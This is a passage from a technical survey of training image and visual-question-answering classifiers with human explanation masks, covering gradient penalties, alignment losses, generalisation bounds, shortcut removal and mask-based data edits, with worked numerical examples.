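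A whole image contains all the information in the object, so the best predictor using the whole image has an in-distribution error no higher than the best predictor using the object alone. Ideal guidance therefore cannot lower the best achievable in-distribution error. In the two-feature example, the best cross-entropy on training-source data is 0.16 with both features and 0.50 with only the core feature. If a guided network does better in-distribution than an ordinary one, as ALIGN did on most of its datasets, the ordinary network must have fallen short of its best, because it had too little data or training did not find the best parameters.

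### How a constraint can replace labelled data

In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) give a theory for the case of too little data. They treat an explanation as a rule that a good model should obey, such as "the gradient on the background is small". Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models that training could choose, and $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ the smaller set of models that break the rule by no more than $\tau$ on average. Training that chooses from $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ is less likely to pick a model that fits the examples by luck, because there are fewer models to choose from.

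Rademacher complexity measures how easily a set of models can fit by luck. Give each of $n$ inputs a random label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the model in the set that matches these labels best, and average its score over many repetitions:

$$R_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

A set that can match pure noise has a high score. With unlimited explained examples, the main theorem of Pukdee and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model $\hat h$ with the fewest training errors in $\mathcal{H}_\tau$ satisfies

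$$\text{err}(\hat h) \le \text{err}(h^*_\tau) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_\tau) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $h^*_\tau$ is the best model that obeys the rule. A stricter rule lowers the complexity term but can raise $\text{err}(h^*_\tau)$, because it may exclude all the good models. The rule need not be perfect to be useful, provided that it removes more luck than quality.

For linear models, the reduction in complexity can be calculated. The model is $h(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$, with weights $w$ of length at most $B$, so its input gradient is $w$ at every input. The rule is that $w$ must point within an angle $\tau$ of a given direction $w'$. The complexity measures how well the best allowed $w$ lines up with $v = \sum_i \sigma_i x_i$, the sum of the $n$ inputs with random signs $\sigma_i$. Without the rule, $w$ can point exactly along $v$, and the best score is $B\lVert v\rVert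 / n$. With the rule, $w$ can turn from $w'$ towards $v$ by at most $\tau$. If the angle $\theta$ between $v$ and $w'$ is between $\tau$ and $90° + \tau$, the best score is therefore multiplied by $\cos(\theta - \tau)$.

In many dimensions, a random $v$ is nearly always close to perpendicular to $w'$, so this factor is close to $\cos(90° - \tau) = \sin \tau$. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the exact bound is

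$$R_n(\mathcal{H}_\tau) \le \frac{B}{\sqrt n}\Big(p \sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}\Big), \qquad p = \text{erf}\Big(\frac{\sqrt d \,\sin \tau}{\sqrt 2}\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that $v$ is within $\tau$ of perpendicular. Without the rule, the bound is $B/\sqrt n$. With 100 dimensions and an angle of 10°, the factor in brackets is about 0.20. Since the bound falls with the square root of $n$, that is worth as much as 25 times the labelled data. If the inputs already cluster along $w'$, the rule adds less.

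However, a mask provides much less information than knowing the right gradient to within 10°, because it identifies only which weights should be zero. The usual bound for a linear model is $BC/\sqrt n$, where $C^2$ is a limit on the average squared length of the inputs. If the background accounts for three quarters of that squared length, a mask that removes it halves $C$, which lowers the bound as much as having four times the labelled data. For networks with one hidden layer, Pukdee and colleagues' bound improves on the standard one only if the gradient is known very precisely, to within $2B/3m$ for $m$ hidden units and a total output weight of at most $B$.

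Unlabelled data can help enforce a rule about a model's gradients, because checking a gradient doesn't require a label. Pukdee and colleagues alternate between training two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns to match the student's current predictions on unlabelled inputs, with a penalty for breaking the rule. The student then learns from the true labels and the teacher's predictions. On YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, with rough keyword-based rules, the student was more accurate than the alternatives at most sizes of labelled dataset. The advantage was largest with few labels, and in theory it disappears as labels accumulate.

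The algorithm in *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) learned faster and generalised better when the dataset was small. The gain was clearest with imbalanced classes, where explanations for the minority group alone substantially improved performance. *CoT Information* (2025) extends the idea to models that learn from worked steps as well as final answers. A wrong model may reach the right answer by the wrong steps, so training on the steps can rule it out sooner. The number of examples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ normally grows as $1/\varepsilon$. With informative steps it grows as $1/\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$, where $\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$ measures how easily the steps and answers together expose a model whose error is above $\varepsilon$.

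The bounds of Pukdee and colleagues assume that the training and test data come from the same source, so they show how guidance can reduce the number of labels needed, but not how it can help when the data shift. The two benefits should respond differently to more data. Needing fewer labels matters less as labels accumulate, but in the two-feature example, a classifier trained on a million more examples from the same source still scores 95% before the shift and 50% after it. If the gain on shifted data disappears as the training set grows, the guidance probably helped by reducing the number of labels needed.

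### When removing a feature hurts with little data

Having fewer models to choose from doesn't guarantee a better choice. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a case where the core features fully determine the target, so the shortcut adds no information. The target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the shortcut is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit it exactly, and training picks the smallest, as gradient descent tends to do.

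Without the shortcut $s$, the smallest weights that fit the training data are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$, which never varied in training. With the shortcut, training puts 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$. Since $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, the model now has an effective weight of $\alpha$ on $z_2$, where the true value is 2. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 4, the shortcut brings this weight closer to the true value. For $\alpha = 5$, it moves the weight further away.

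Whether removing a shortcut helps or hurts depends on how the shortcut relates to the target in parts of the data that the training examples did not cover. Khani and Liang prove that removal can still do harm even when the dataset is balanced so that the shortcut and the label are unrelated. They also found that removing one shortcut can increase dependence on another. For example, a network predicting who wears lipstick in celebrity photographs became more sensitive to earrings after they removed hair colour. By training on a model's own predictions for unlabelled examples, they removed the shortcut with almost no loss of average accuracy.

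### When an explanation contains something new

So far, the model has received the constraint in a form it could use. Hase and Bansal's formal account shows how much that assumes. They describe training as a search for the parameters $\theta$ that are most probable given inputs $X$ and labels $Y$:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Explanations can change the prior $p(\theta)$ only through an interpretation, which is a rule for converting explanations into preferences among models. With a gradient penalty, the developer writes that rule into the loss. Hase and Bansal favour a model that retrieves old explanations and takes them as input alongside each new example, and this model has to learn the rule from data.

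One test used sequences of numbers. The label depends on which of two particular numbers occurs more often, and the explanation lists this pair together with a decoy pair. A marker in the sequence determines which pair counts. When the decoy agreed with the true pair only half the time in training, accuracy exceeded 99%. When the two pairs always agreed, training did not reward the model for reading the explanation correctly, and accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model gets by answering yes if either pair points to yes. Explanations that listed only the true pair failed in both cases, although a person would find them clearer.

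From such experiments, Hase and Bansal derive six conditions. In principle, an explanation can help only if the model can infer something relevant from it that it cannot infer as well from the input alone. The other five concern retrieval in practice:

- An easily computed feature must link explanations to new inputs. Without one, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
- Explanations of some examples must be relevant to others.
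- The classifier must know, or be able to learn, how to interpret them.
- The classifier must be reasonably good before the retriever starts to learn.
- The retriever must be reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn.

A penalty on gradients involves no retrieval, so the conditions about links and retrievers do not apply to it, but those about relevance and interpretation still do. In the two-feature example, the instruction "ignore the shortcut" also meets the condition of principle, because the model could not learn from any number of training labels that the shortcut will fail when the data shift. The instruction adds nothing if the model would not have used the shortcut anyway.

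### Where the assumptions fail

The core feature may also become less reliable. If it agrees with the label only 60% of the time at test, the restricted classifier scores 60%, and a shortcut that still agrees 65% of the time would have done better. The assumption that $P(y \mid x^{(obj)})$ stays the same can fail even if the object looks the same. Suppose a sign on a chest X-ray is present in 80% of patients with pneumonia and absent in 80% of those without. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with the sign has a 68% chance of the disease. At the NIH's rate of 1.2%, the chance is 5%. A network that looks only at the lungs would still badly overestimate the chance of pneumonia if it were trained at Mount Sinai and used at the NIH.

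Restricting the evidence helps less when the rationale is incomplete. Suppose an object has three core features, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others for a given label. A majority vote of the three is right 89.6% of the time. The unrestricted classifier follows the core features when all three agree and the shortcut otherwise, so it scores 75.2% when the shortcut matches the label only half the time. A mask that keeps all three features improves on that score by about 14 points, while one that keeps a single feature improves on it by only 5. The single-feature mask helps only if the shortcut's agreement with the label falls below 60%, whereas the complete mask helps once it falls below 80%.

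Finally, the model must obey the constraint on new data. If it ignored the shortcut on 90% of the shifted images and followed it on the rest, the classifier in the two-feature example would score 77% and keep most of its gain. If it obeyed the constraint only on its training images, there would be no gain on the shifted ones. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so constraining it on one explained example constrains it on all of them. For more flexible models, Pukdee and colleagues bound how much worse the average violation can be on new examples than on the $k$ explained ones. One term of the bound is $\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/2k}$, which is 0.12 for 150 explained examples at 95% confidence, on a scale where the worst violation is 1. Another term grows with the complexity of the rule. The bound covers only new examples from the same source as the explained ones.

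In their experiments with small networks, a plain penalty on the explanation loss generalised poorly to new inputs, while the teacher and student came closer to the correct gradients. A model can have a zero gradient for a feature at a training point and still depend on that feature, as with the decoy square at full brightness. According to *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), penalising gradients therefore makes a model ignore irrelevant features only if the model is also forced to be smooth. Enough smoothing fixes this, but it can also make the model too simple to predict well.

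## Penalising and aligning attribution maps

Attribution-constraining objectives are meant to stop a classifier from using the wrong evidence by training its attribution map. Some penalise high attribution outside the human mask, and others also reward high attribution inside it. Early tests with planted shortcuts gave large accuracy gains, but gains on real images were mostly smaller. A classifier can also satisfy such an objective almost perfectly while still relying on the shortcut.

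### One training step

Each training example consists of an input, its label and a mask, which the classifier no longer needs after training. A forward pass gives the prediction loss as usual. A backward pass from the class score to the input then produces the attribution map, and the explanation loss compares this map with the mask. A second backward pass computes the gradient of the combined loss with respect to the parameters, which is used to update them.

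Because the map consists of derivatives, training a network on it requires second derivatives. Suppose a network multiplies an irrelevant pixel $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, giving the score $abx$. The input gradient is $ab$ and the penalty is $(ab)^2$. The derivative of the penalty is $2ab^2$ with respect to $a$ and $2a^2b$ with respect to $b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the penalty is 9 and these derivatives are 18 and 6. A gradient descent step of size 0.01 changes the weights to 0.82 and 2.94, which lowers the penalty to about 5.8 and makes the score less sensitive to the pixel.

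Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, estimate that the extra pass for even the simplest gradient penalties more than doubles the memory needed for training. Maps from late layers, such as Grad-CAM, add less overhead because the first backward pass can stop at the layer used.

### Penalties outside the mask

Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients on irrelevant pixels but do not reward them on relevant ones. A confident classifier may rightly have small gradients even on relevant evidence, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. If $M_d$ is 1 for pixels inside the mask and 0 outside, their explanation loss for one image is

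$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_d \Big( (1 - M_d)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k \Big)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. They report that logarithms worked best in practice, and the case of two classes suggests why. Let $z$ be the difference between the two class scores and $p$ the probability of the first class. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$, while the gradient of the summed logarithms is $(1-2p)$ times it. At $p = 0.99$, these factors are 0.0099 and −0.98. A penalty on the probability would nearly vanish for confident predictions, which are most of them by the end of training. The logarithmic version vanishes only at $p = 0.5$, where the classifier is undecided.

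Besides the decoy digits, Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on tiny coloured images that a classifier could sort by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without the penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising gradients on the corners made it learn the other rule instead. This required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some masked images.

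When the mask penalised everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 labelled examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But penalising the corners, which forced the network to learn the other rule, reduced accuracy on small training sets.

*GradMask* changes what the penalty measures. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, worked with medical scans in which a mask outlines the lesion. Their basic version penalises the gradient of the "unhealthy" score $\hat y_1$ outside the lesion. Their contrast version instead penalises the gradient of the gap between the two scores:

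$$L_{\text{exp}} = \Big\lVert \frac{\partial\, |\hat y_1 - \hat y_0|}{\partial x} \cdot (1 - M) \Big\rVert_2.$$

Suppose brightness $s$ outside the lesion raises both scores equally, with $\hat y_1 = 3s + t$ and $\hat y_0 = 3s - t$, where $t$ comes from the lesion. The basic version penalises the slope of 3, although $s$ has no effect on the diagnosis. The contrast version does not penalise this slope, because $s$ cancels out of the difference between the scores.

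Simpson and colleagues trained on 64 or 128 samples and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. With the contrast penalty, test AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for heart scans. For brain tumours it fell from 0.826 to 0.798, although they report only gains in their summary. These changes are similar to or smaller than the variation between seeds. The researchers designed the experiment to measure overfitting on small datasets, not accuracy at a new hospital.

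Rieger and colleagues' method, CDEP, avoids gradients of gradients by using contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of pixels forward through the network. At every layer, it splits the activations into a part $\beta$ that it attributes to the group and a part $\gamma$ for everything else. At the output, the two parts add up to the class scores, and $\beta$ is the group's importance. The training loss adds up $|\beta - \text{target}|$, with a target of zero for a group that the model should ignore. Because $\beta$ is computed in a forward pass, training on it needs only one ordinary backward pass. Developers can also freeze the network's early layers and train only the last few, which saves more time and memory.

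Contextual decomposition can score groups of pixels as well as single pixels, which matters when the shortcut covers the object itself. Rieger and colleagues gave each class of handwritten digit its own colour and inverted the colours in the test set. A mask can't separate a digit's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. So they used CDEP to penalise the importance of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues left it at 0.2%. On decoy digits, where the shortcut is separate from the digit, the gradient penalty reached 99.0%, slightly above CDEP's 97.2%, and ordinary training reached 60.1%.

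The test of CDEP on real images used the skin lesion collection in which about half of the benign images, and none of the malignant ones, show a coloured patch. A program found the patches by colour, so nobody had to draw masks. On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 after ordinary training and 0.89 with CDEP. Discarding the training images with patches gave 0.88, about half of the improvement, without using any explanations.

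The gradient penalty reduced AUC to 0.75, but the comparison was uneven because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings. In the lesion tests by Friedrich and colleagues, where no guided method beat ordinary training, the gradient penalty and CDEP were nearly level, at 88.1% and 87.9% accuracy. The order clearly reversed on pictures of clothing with decoy squares, where the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4% and CDEP raised it to 76.7%.

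Gradient penalties can be difficult to train even when the task is simple. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell images with one cross from images with two. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one at test. Ordinary training led to an AUC of zero. The penalties of Ross and colleagues and of GradMask stopped the networks from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best achievable score. On chest X-rays, the researchers found no strong link between better maps and better generalisation.

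### Biologists correct a plant-disease classifier

In the skin lesion and decoy tests, researchers knew the shortcut before they started. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used attribution maps to discover one. They photographed small discs of sugar beet leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some discs were healthy and others were infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 99%.

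This was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted leaf tissue in healthy samples but the agar in infected ones. Measurements confirmed that the agar reflected light differently depending on whether the leaf on it was infected. A plant biologist decided that the network should never use the background and supplied masks covering the whole leaf disc. Schramowski and colleagues then retrained the network with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, applying it to gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the input pixels.

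Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%, and the maps moved to the leaf, often to the disease spots themselves. There were no images without the agar clue, so the researchers made some by overwriting the background of the test images. When they filled it with the average colour of the background, accuracy was 81% for the original network and 87% for the corrected one. With the average colour of the whole image, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one 82%. The corrected network did better with both colours, but the size of the improvement depends on an arbitrary choice of colour, and neither filling is a substitute for leaves photographed in a field.

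The same correction failed on ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely. They attribute this to the wavelengths available, because the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used light outside the visible range, which a colour photograph does not record. A penalty can discourage a network from using one source of evidence, but the network needs another good enough to replace it.

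Schramowski and colleagues also asked 106 people to judge a simulated classifier as it improved. People trusted it less when its explanations settled on the wrong rule, even if its predictions were correct. This supports using correct explanations to earn trust, but it also means a tidy but misleading map could lead people to trust a classifier they shouldn't.

### Aligning the map with the mask

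A map that is zero everywhere minimises a penalty applied only outside the mask. Alignment losses also specify where the map should have high values. GRADIA uses the average absolute difference between map and mask. Another option is cross-entropy, which treats each map value as the predicted probability that the pixel belongs to the mask. A cosine loss, $1 - \langle E, M\rangle / (\lVert E\rVert\,\lVert M\rVert)$ for a map $E$ and mask $M$, compares only their patterns, so doubling every value in the map does not change the loss.

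These losses assume that map values and mask values are on comparable scales. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compares rankings instead. It uses VQA-CP, a visual question answering dataset whose common answers differ between training and test. For questions about sport, the most common answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" at test, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly.

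The method, HINT, starts with regions that an object detector has found. For some questions, volunteers had received a blurred picture and sharpened the parts they needed to answer. HINT gives each region a human score, $E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}})$, from the average human attention inside and outside it. The network's score $\alpha$ for the region is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The ranking loss adds up the gaps between network scores for every pair $\mathcal{S}$ of regions that the network orders differently from people:

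$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{(r', r) \in \mathcal{S}} |\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}|.$$

For a question about the colour of some bananas, suppose the human scores are 0.9 for the bananas, 0.4 for the market stand and 0.1 for the wall, and the network's scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the bananas and the stand are in the wrong order, so the loss is 0.3. Raising the bananas' score just above the stand's removes the loss. Setting all the network's scores to zero also removes it, and only the prediction loss discourages this solution, in which a small change anywhere in the picture has no effect on the answer.

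With human attention maps for 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73% and on the ordinary version of the dataset from 62.85% to 63.38%. Supervising the network's attention weights, which set how much of each region's information the later layers receive, did not help, and accuracy on VQA-CP was 39.37%. Selvaraju and colleagues masked regions and measured how far the answer's score changed. The rank correlation with this change was 0.10 for attention weights and 0.48 for gradients. The later layers can leave a region's information unused even when its attention weight is high.

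The gain was very uneven. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose by 22 points, from 45.21% to 67.27%. Questions about numbers got slightly worse, and all other questions improved by about 3 points. A network that had learned to look at the right objects should have improved more on questions about what those objects are. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, later matched the overall gain with random cues.

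Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model may respond to the right object for the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, their baseline answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, while relying on the banana in the picture. Their method therefore has two losses. The first looks at a set of regions that probably includes the important one, and requires the correct answer to be at least as sensitive to one of them as to any region outside the set. Let $v^*$ be the region that comes closest to meeting this requirement. The second loss takes up to five wrong answers $a$ that the model ranks above the correct answer $a_{\text{gt}}$, and compares how sensitive each is to that region:

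$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a} w(a)\,\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a_{\text{gt}}, v^*)\big).$$

Here $S$ is the sensitivity, which Wu and Mooney calculate from gradients much as HINT does. The weight $w(a)$ is small for wrong answers that are close in meaning to the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

Before this training, the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key region than the correct answer was on 35.5% of test questions. This share fell to 19.6% afterwards. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.5%, and the first loss alone raised it to 47.8%. But Wu and Mooney got 48.5% without human explanations, by picking regions that matched nouns in the question and answer. On the ordinary dataset, accuracy fell from 63.5% to about 62.2%.

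### Choosing the loss, the map and the layer

These studies used different datasets, networks and maps, so their results don't show which design is best. Rao, Böhle and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023). They trained networks to name the objects in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two standard collections in which a picture can contain several kinds of object. The masks were bounding boxes, rectangles around each object that take less work to draw than exact outlines but include some background. To save time, they guided the map of only one randomly chosen object class per image at each training step.

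They compared four losses. Three were the absolute difference (L1), a cross-entropy loss that counts only pixels inside the box, and a penalty on squared map values outside it. The fourth was a new one, the Energy loss. If $E^+$ is the map with its negative values removed, the Energy loss is minus the share of the map that lies inside the box:

$$L_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum_d M_d\, E^+_d}{\sum_d E^+_d}.$$

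A map with four cells shows how the losses differ. The box covers the first two cells, but the object fills only the first. Lower values are better.

| Map | Energy | L1 | Cross-entropy | Outside penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 0, 0 (mostly on the object) | −1 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (fills the box) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (bright everywhere) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The L1 and cross-entropy losses favour a map that fills the whole box, including any background in the box's corners. Even a map that is bright everywhere minimises this cross-entropy loss. The Energy loss and the outside penalty do not constrain which features the network uses inside the box.

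The experiments largely followed this pattern. Rao and colleagues measured classification by F1, which combines the share of predicted objects that are present with the share of present objects that the network finds. The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and the share of the map inside the box. L1 gave the best trade-off between F1 and IoU, which measures the overlap between map and box and so rewards maps that fill the box. When they enlarged the boxes by up to 50% during training, L1 results got much worse, while Energy results hardly changed.

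They also compared different kinds of map. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. A third kind comes from B-cos networks, which are designed so that each class score can be written as a sum of contributions from the pixels. At pixel level, B-cos networks gave the best maps. One had 71.7% of its map inside the boxes and an F1 of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for the best ordinary network. At the last layer, guidance improved the maps of every kind of network.

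Guiding a later layer also improved the pixel-level maps of B-cos networks and made training up to about twice as fast. With boxes for only 1% of the VOC training images (25 images), the share of the map inside the boxes rose by as much as 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them.

Some guided networks classified better than their unguided versions. The best example, guided through integrated gradients, gained 1.4 points of F1 and 7.2 points in the share of its map inside the boxes. Overall, however, better maps came with lower F1. Rao and colleagues point out that the training and test photographs were similar, so background clues that helped in training still helped at test.

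They tested the effect of changing the background on Waterbirds-100, a set of synthetic images of birds pasted onto landscapes. In the training images, landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. With boxes for 1% of the training images, the Energy loss raised overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%, and accuracy on waterbirds on land, which they report as the worst group, from 43.4% to 56.1%. The L1 loss raised these figures to 69.5% and 51.1%.

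They then reversed the task. The labels became "land" and "water", and the mask covered everything outside the box. Since bird and background always match in training, the two tasks have the same training images and effectively the same labels, so only the mask differs. Without guidance, networks put 43.4% of the waterbirds on land in the water class and 56.6% in the land class. Guidance towards the bird raised the first figure to 56.1%, and guidance towards the background raised the second to 62.8%. A side effect unrelated to the mask's position could not push the same pictures in opposite directions, so this is good evidence that the mask's content matters, at least when object and shortcut occupy different places. Even so, guidance towards the bird left accuracy on these images only slightly above chance.

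### Satisfying the loss without changing the behaviour

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. Suppose a network's output depends on a shortcut $s$, which is either −1 or 1, through $f(s) = \tanh(10s)$. This function rises steeply around $s = 0$ and is almost flat elsewhere. At $s = \pm 1$ its slope is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, so a squared penalty on the slope is only about $7 \times 10^{-15}$, even though flipping $s$ moves the output from one extreme to the other. Taking logarithms of the final probabilities doesn't help if the flat function is inside the network, because the gradient still passes through it.

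The penalty can even drive a network into this state. Replace the 10 with an adjustable weight $w$, so that the penalty at $s = \pm 1$ is

$$P(w) = w^2\,\big(1 - \tanh^2 w\big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero at $w = 0$, rises to about 0.20 at $w = 0.77$, and falls to 0.0009 at $w = 3$. If $w$ starts between zero and 0.77, lowering the penalty shrinks $w$, and the network learns to ignore the shortcut, as intended. If $w$ starts above 0.77, lowering the penalty increases $w$, and the output depends more strongly on the shortcut. The prediction loss also pushes $w$ up whenever the shortcut predicts the training labels.

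Some other maps would detect this dependence. Integrated gradients from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$ give a score of $\tanh(10) - \tanh(0)$, almost exactly 1, because the path crosses the steep part of the curve. But the score depends on which blank image is used. If that image is black, a black decoy square gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it.

The problem also arises between training points. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* describes a small network meant to classify points by their horizontal position and ignore their height. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at every training point but curved between them, so the network still used height for points it had not seen. Strong penalties on the size of the weights straightened the boundary.

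The remedy proposed there is to train on the worst outcome over a range of values for the irrelevant feature. If the range around $s = 1$ extends to −1, it includes the value that flips the output, so the network can't keep its dependence on $s$ and still have a low loss. A range from 0.5 to 1.5 would miss the flip. The worst case is also hard to find when the irrelevant region contains many pixels. The best results came from combining this training with a gradient penalty.

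Other researchers have deliberately produced maps that conceal what a model does. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) reviews two kinds of attack. In one, an attacker changes an input imperceptibly so that the map highlights features the attacker chose. In the other, the attacker changes the model's parameters so that its maps are wrong for many inputs while its predictions stay accurate. Some of these attacks hid a model's discriminatory bias.

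An attack on the parameters has nearly the same objective as explanation-guided learning, which is to keep the predictions accurate while moving the map towards a chosen target. The attacker wants the model's reasoning to stay the same and the developer wants it to change, but the loss has no term for either outcome. The result depends on whether the loss is easier to lower by changing the reasoning or by changing only the map. The attacks show that a model can have accurate predictions and a misleading map, but not how often ordinary guided training produces such a model.

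Wicker and colleagues group the remedies by whether they change the explanation or the training. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, or averaging the maps from several explanation methods, gives a steadier map. During training, developers can penalise curvature (how fast the gradient changes), or search for nearby inputs with very different maps and train on those. These defences work against known attacks but don't guarantee protection against better ones.

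Wicker and colleagues therefore calculate a guarantee. They replace each input value or parameter with an interval and carry the intervals through both the forward and the backward pass. For example, if a weight lies between 1 and 2 and the slope of the next function lies between 0 and 1, their product must lie between 0 and 2. The resulting range contains every gradient an attacker could produce within the given limits. It is wider than necessary, but calculating it takes only about as much computation as four forward passes, and training can narrow it. Of the methods they compared, only theirs produced networks with guaranteed maps on all six datasets.

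Such a guarantee covers only the chosen neighbourhood. For $\tanh(10s)$, the slope is only $6 \times 10^{-7}$ at $s = 0.9$, so a guarantee for inputs within 0.1 of $s = 1$ would certify a blank map even though the network relies entirely on the shortcut. A larger neighbourhood would include the steep part but also restrict the network more. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, Wicker and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood until the classifier became linear, which made its gradient the same everywhere but left it unable to separate the crescents.

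## Using human masks to change the training inputs

A developer can also use human masks to edit the training images, without including an attribution map in the loss. A network can keep an attribution penalty low while its answers still depend on a decoy square. Including training images with the wrong square prevents this, because a network that relied on the square would misclassify them. Most of these methods also avoid second derivatives, and some work with classifiers that have no gradients.

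### Hiding the background or the object

Let the mask $M$ be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and let $\hat x$ be a filler, such as plain grey. The mask gives two edited versions of an image $x$, one with only the object and one with only the background:

$$x_{\text{obj}} = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot \hat x, \qquad x_{\text{bg}} = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot \hat x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, define a loss for each. Their Sufficiency loss is the usual cross-entropy between $f(x_{\text{obj}})$ and the original label, since the object alone should be enough to classify the image. Their Uncertainty loss measures how far $f(x_{\text{bg}})$ is from giving all $K$ classes the same probability:

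$$L_{\text{unc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \frac{1/K}{p_k}.$$

With two classes, the loss is zero for a 50–50 prediction and about 1.6 for a prediction of 99% to 1%.

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tried a uniform target and found that it did little to remove shortcuts. They instead chose the loss $-\log(1-p_y)$, which only penalises the network for predicting the original class $y$. With two classes, this is equivalent to reversing the label. A photograph of a waterbird with the bird removed becomes a "landbird" example with a lake in it, which contradicts the shortcut of predicting "waterbird" from water.

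Whether such edits remove a shortcut depends on whether the classifier can tell that an image has been edited. In the earlier example, the core feature is right 80% of the time and the shortcut 95%. Adding one copy of every training example with the shortcut set at random lowers the shortcut's agreement with the label to 72.5% across the enlarged training set. The best classifier then follows the core feature and scores 80% however the shortcut behaves at test. If the copies have a blank in place of the shortcut, the best classifier can learn to follow the core feature when the shortcut is blank and the shortcut otherwise. It still scores 50% on shifted data, where the shortcut is always visible. The Uncertainty loss has the same weakness, because a classifier can learn to answer 50–50 whenever it sees a filled hole.

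Real networks reuse the same filters for both kinds of image, so they usually gain something even from obvious edits. Chang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. One of its test sets pastes each object onto a background from a different class. Accuracy on this set was 47.5% after ordinary training and 53.3% after training that added copies with shuffled background pixels. The added copies also raised accuracy on unaltered test images from 82.0% to 83.5%, even though the backgrounds in those images are helpful. A misleading background raised the probability of its own class by 10.1 percentage points after ordinary training and by 9.2 after training with shuffled backgrounds. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from better recognition of the objects, with only slightly less reliance on backgrounds.

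Removing the object and painting in a plausible background lowered reliance further, to 7.4 points, but accuracy rose only to 50.0%. Combining both kinds of edit with a gradient penalty gave the highest accuracy, 55.5%, and the lowest reliance, 6.8 points.

### Fillers and mask boundaries

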